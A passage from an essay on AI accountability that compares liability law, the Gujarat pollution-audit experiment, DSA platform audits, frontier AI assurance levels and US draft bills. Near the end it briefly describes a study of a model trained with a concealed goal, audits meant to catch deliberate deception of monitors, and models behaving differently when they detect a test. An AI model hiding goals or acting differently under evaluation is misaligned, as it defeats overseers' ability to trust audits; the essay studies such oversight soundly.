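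How long companies must keep records also matters. Under the AI Act, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but automatic logs for as little as six months. Colorado's new law requires records such as version numbers and lists of changes to be kept for three years, and developers must notify the organizations using their software of important updates. The invented hospital received no such notice, but a real hospital in Colorado could not rely on this law, which exempts health-care providers from those duties except in employment decisions. The families would also need the old version of the model itself, not just its version number, and the law does not require the developer to keep it.

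The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people in this position. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year.

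A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, and member states have to apply it by December 9, 2026, to products sold after that date. It imposes strict liability, so the woman's family would have to prove that the triage tool was defective and caused her death, but not that the vendor was careless. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the vendor refuses or if the tool did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.

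Under strict liability, complete documentation does not excuse a manufacturer from liability for a defective product. The hypothetical firm bought documents instead of a fix because they reduced its loss, and strict liability would remove much of that benefit. Some could remain, because a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that the defect was undiscoverable given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and good test records would help prove this.

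The directive leaves some problems of proof unsolved, such as how a family can show that the update caused a particular death when the chance is only 17 percent for each of the 60. Courts can ease the burden of proof when a case is technically very complex, but the family must still show that the defect or its link to the death is likely. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, such as death, injury and destroyed property, so a job applicant rejected by a biased tool has to rely on discrimination law and whatever records she can get from the employer.

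## When checking makes the checked thing safer

Records help injured people only if they are accurate. Many of the records described so far came from checks that the checked organization largely controlled, by choosing the auditor, the data or the acceptable level of risk. Defenders of auditing can admit that such checks fail and still reject the wider critique, because they think the checks were badly designed and that better ones would make what they check safer. Their best evidence comes from factories in western India.

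### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factory chose and paid its auditor, and often paid less for the audit than the measurements would have cost.

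*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories around two cities under new rules. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Other factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

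| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: repeat measurements just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

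About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the entire legal limit of 30. The decline was mostly in wastewater and among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern probably arose because honest reports exposed the dirtiest factories to the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

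The size of the effect is uncertain. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers introduced their changes together, so they could not separate the effect of each one, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They also warned that the people repeating the measurements might start to collude with auditors over time. The new rules did not increase participation, since roughly 30 percent of factories in each group filed no audit.

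Power's argument explains the old system well, because the reports did not describe the real factories. It would have more trouble explaining the remedy, which was more checking. The repeat measurements checked the auditors' work, but they were not what Power calls "control of control", because the engineers measured the chimney emissions again instead of reviewing the auditors' procedures.

Few audit systems work this way, and a critic can still ask why. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. After Enron collapsed, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Badly designed audits may survive because they suit the companies that pay for them. Gujarat is a partial exception because its regulator adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015.

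### Plans that firms write for themselves

AI laws mostly use management-based regulation, which requires firms to study their own risks and make a plan but lets them choose the means. Few send anyone to take measurements. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call the government a "meta-regulator" under this approach because it oversees how firms regulate themselves. This role is very close to Power's control of control, so evidence that management-based regulation works would count against his argument more directly than the Gujarat experiment does.

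In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compared rules that require firms to plan with two older approaches, in which a government requires a particular technology, such as a filter, or limits results, such as emissions. Planning rules make most sense where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and results are hard to measure. In food safety, one of their cases, a fish processor and a juice maker face different hazards, and an inspector cannot test every package, so each firm has to identify the points at which food could become contaminated and monitor them. Coglianese and Lazer thought this could be effective, but warned that regulators have to step in at several stages and that "good management" is ambiguous.

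The economist Lori Bennear tested this approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen US states had required factories to write plans for managing toxic chemicals, though most did not require them to carry the plans out. Using data on about 31,000 plants, Bennear found that releases fell by nearly 30 percent more where plants had to plan, though the effect faded after about six years. The plants reported their own releases, and the states that adopted the rules may have differed from the others in ways she could not fully account for. Still, the result suggests that requiring a document can change how people work, perhaps because people who have to list their chemicals notice which ones they are wasting.

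Planning rules for AI are harder to test than the ones Bennear studied. Bennear could test those rules because American factories must report toxic releases whether or not their state requires a plan. Planning rules are most attractive where results are hard to measure, which also makes it hard to find out whether the rules work. The EU's AI Act and California's law on safety frameworks both rely heavily on planning, and neither creates a public count of harm as complete as the one Bennear used.

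### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities whose main purpose is managing safety, such as audits, training and risk registers, from the actual prevention of injury. They call the first safety work and the second the safety of work. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may prevent injuries, but organizations also use it for other purposes, and its contribution to safety has to be demonstrated case by case.

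*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) reported that safety professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social tasks, and found it hard to work on physical safety. They often could not state the objective of what they were doing. Because the study was an ethnography, it could not show how many injuries their work prevented. In the talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) used "clutter" for procedures and documents that may add nothing to safety and can even increase risk by creating negative attitudes.

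This distinction is about what people do rather than the evidence they leave, so it differs from the one between process and outcome evidence. Applying it to AI is an extrapolation. A test that shows a safeguard failing produces outcome evidence, but if nobody repairs the safeguard, the test was only safety work. An activity that produces process evidence can also make a system safer, as when the hospital's risk register led the team to change the model's alerts. One way to identify clutter is to suspend an activity for a trial period and see whether hazards it used to catch go unnoticed. That is reasonable for a duplicate form but reckless for a safeguard against rare disasters, because years without an accident would prove little.

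### Outside auditors and the Digital Services Act

Some commercial AI systems improved after an audit. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the programs again. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7 to 17.0 percent at IBM, from 34.5 to 4.1 percent at Face++ and from 20.8 to 1.5 percent at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent.

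The auditors had no contract with the companies, took no money from them and needed only the access that any customer could buy. No regulator could impose a penalty, so the pressure on the companies came from publication. In Gujarat it came from the threat of closure, and reports went only to the factory and the regulator. The evidence here is limited because both rounds used the same photographs, so companies could have tuned their programs to them, and because there were no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. A more accurate program can also still cause harm.

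Most AI systems are harder to test from outside. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues reviewed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make the owners of algorithms accountable. They wanted institutions to give independent auditors access, hold those auditors to standards and make companies respond to the findings.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has some of these features. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be audited yearly on whether they meet their duties, including the duty to assess risks to society from their recommendation algorithms. Auditors must have access to the relevant data and premises, and platforms must publish the reports, though they may remove confidential information. Platforms that break the law can be fined up to 6 percent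 of worldwide turnover. But each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, and an auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Auditors in Gujarat misreported under the old rules there even though those rules set a three-year limit.

In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned that established audit firms would bring their standard methods to the new field of algorithmic auditing, and that subcontracting, tight deadlines and the firms' other business interests could crowd out ambitious ideas for examining algorithms.

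The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), published in late 2024, gave the critics partial support. The four largest accounting firms did most of the audits. Many platforms received a negative overall opinion, so the audits were not a mere formality, although failing a single duty is enough to produce that result. On risks to society, however, auditors tended to check whether a platform had carried out and documented its assessment, often against benchmarks the platform had supplied, and said less about whether the assessment was right. The European Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation opened two years earlier, before any of these reports existed. The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to request platforms' internal data. This access may eventually do more than the yearly audit, because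 the researchers choose the questions and the platform does not pay them.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes telling readers how far they can trust an audit of the most capable AI models. It sets out four assurance levels, which rise with the time and access the auditor has.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
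| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, tests of several versions of the model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with logs and staff interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, full access to models and decisions | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
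| 4. Very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The scheme addresses the expectations gap by requiring auditors to declare what they could not have found. The paper also warns against auditing "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant", which is Power's worry too. For example, an auditor could approve a company's main public product and never see a riskier model that its staff use internally.

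In January 2026, the paper described Level 1 as the peak of existing practice, recommended Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and described Levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms, and limits how far an auditor may depend on one client, but the audited company can still pay the auditor until Level 3. That is late compared with Gujarat, where the method of payment changed at the start, without any new technology. Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in how this market develops, although they also call for a body to audit the auditors.

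Some evidence suggests that access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. One unsuccessful team is too few to measure the value of access, but a Level 1 auditor works under similar conditions to that team.

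### Government evaluators inside the company

US lawmakers are now deciding who should check frontier developers. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. Opinions differ on what independence requires. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment does not depend on the results. That condition rules out the crudest form of pressure, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of another contract, an incentive that random assignment removed in Gujarat.

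According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, instead rely on independent verification organizations for the testing.

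*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the bill would also require paperwork in the form of safety frameworks and incident reports. But the evaluators would examine the models directly, so the draft is a real alternative to control of control.

| | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker can examine | Who sees the result | What can follow |
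|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | Emissions | The factory and the regulator | Severe penalties on paper, but the regulator barely reviewed reports |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, from a central fund | Emissions, with a fifth of readings repeated | The factory and the regulator | Closure or loss of utilities, mainly for the dirtiest |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Data, premises and algorithms | The public, with redactions | Fines after a Commission investigation |
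| Level 1 audit | Usually the developer | One AI system and some documents | Largely up to the developer | Nothing automatic |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Models, before internal or public use | The government | A blocked release, civil penalties |

Government evaluators have weaknesses of their own. Gujarat turned to private auditors in 1996 because its inspectors seemed to be failing. Inspectors who work inside a company for years may also come to share its point of view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at reactors, limits this by moving them after at most seven years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, but only if the agency has enough staff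 and tools to keep up with every release.

The draft would also take effect slowly. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost immediately. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay these auditors themselves, they will repeat the feature of the old Gujarat system that the experiment was designed to remove.

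### What a meter cannot do for AI

Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to other industries, and AI differs from factory pollution in important ways. In Gujarat, two people could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe within days and expect similar numbers. The law had already set limits, and nobody disputed that less sewage in a river was better. A few AI systems come close to meeting these conditions. For example, a health authority could pick a random sample of a hospital's patients, compare the triage model's rankings with the final diagnoses and fine the hospital for false figures.

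Even there, honest reporting would not be enough. A repeat measurement would have confirmed the hospital's overall miss rate without exposing the failures among older patients. Repeating a measurement catches a false number, but it doesn't reveal that the hospital chose the wrong number to report. The checker has to be free to look at the records in ways the hospital did not plan for to discover that.

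AI systems also change faster than factories. A company can alter a filter or give a model a new tool the day after the auditors leave, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some audit conclusions are likely to become misleading within days or weeks. Factories could cheat similarly by running their cleaning equipment only on the day of a scheduled visit, which is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced. AI models may add to the problem, because some perform differently when they detect a test.

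Gujarat also had enough factories (hundreds) and audit firms (dozens) to assign auditors at random and rank them by accuracy. If five frontier developers were each audited once a year, repeating a fifth of the audits would mean only one repeat a year. Regulators could instead test auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who proposed secretly changing the conditions an inspector is supposed to monitor and checking whether the inspector reports the change. An AI regulator could give auditors a copy of a model with a known flaw, much as Anthropic's researchers did, and pay more to those who find it.

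This works only for flaws that someone already knows how to create. Nobody can plant the slow loss of nurses' skills in a test model, or measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe by waiting to see how often it happens. An auditor with full access and no financial tie to the developer could truthfully report that safeguards withstood 10,000 attacks. She would still have to judge how closely those attacks resembled future ones, and no engineer could return two weeks later to measure whether she was right.
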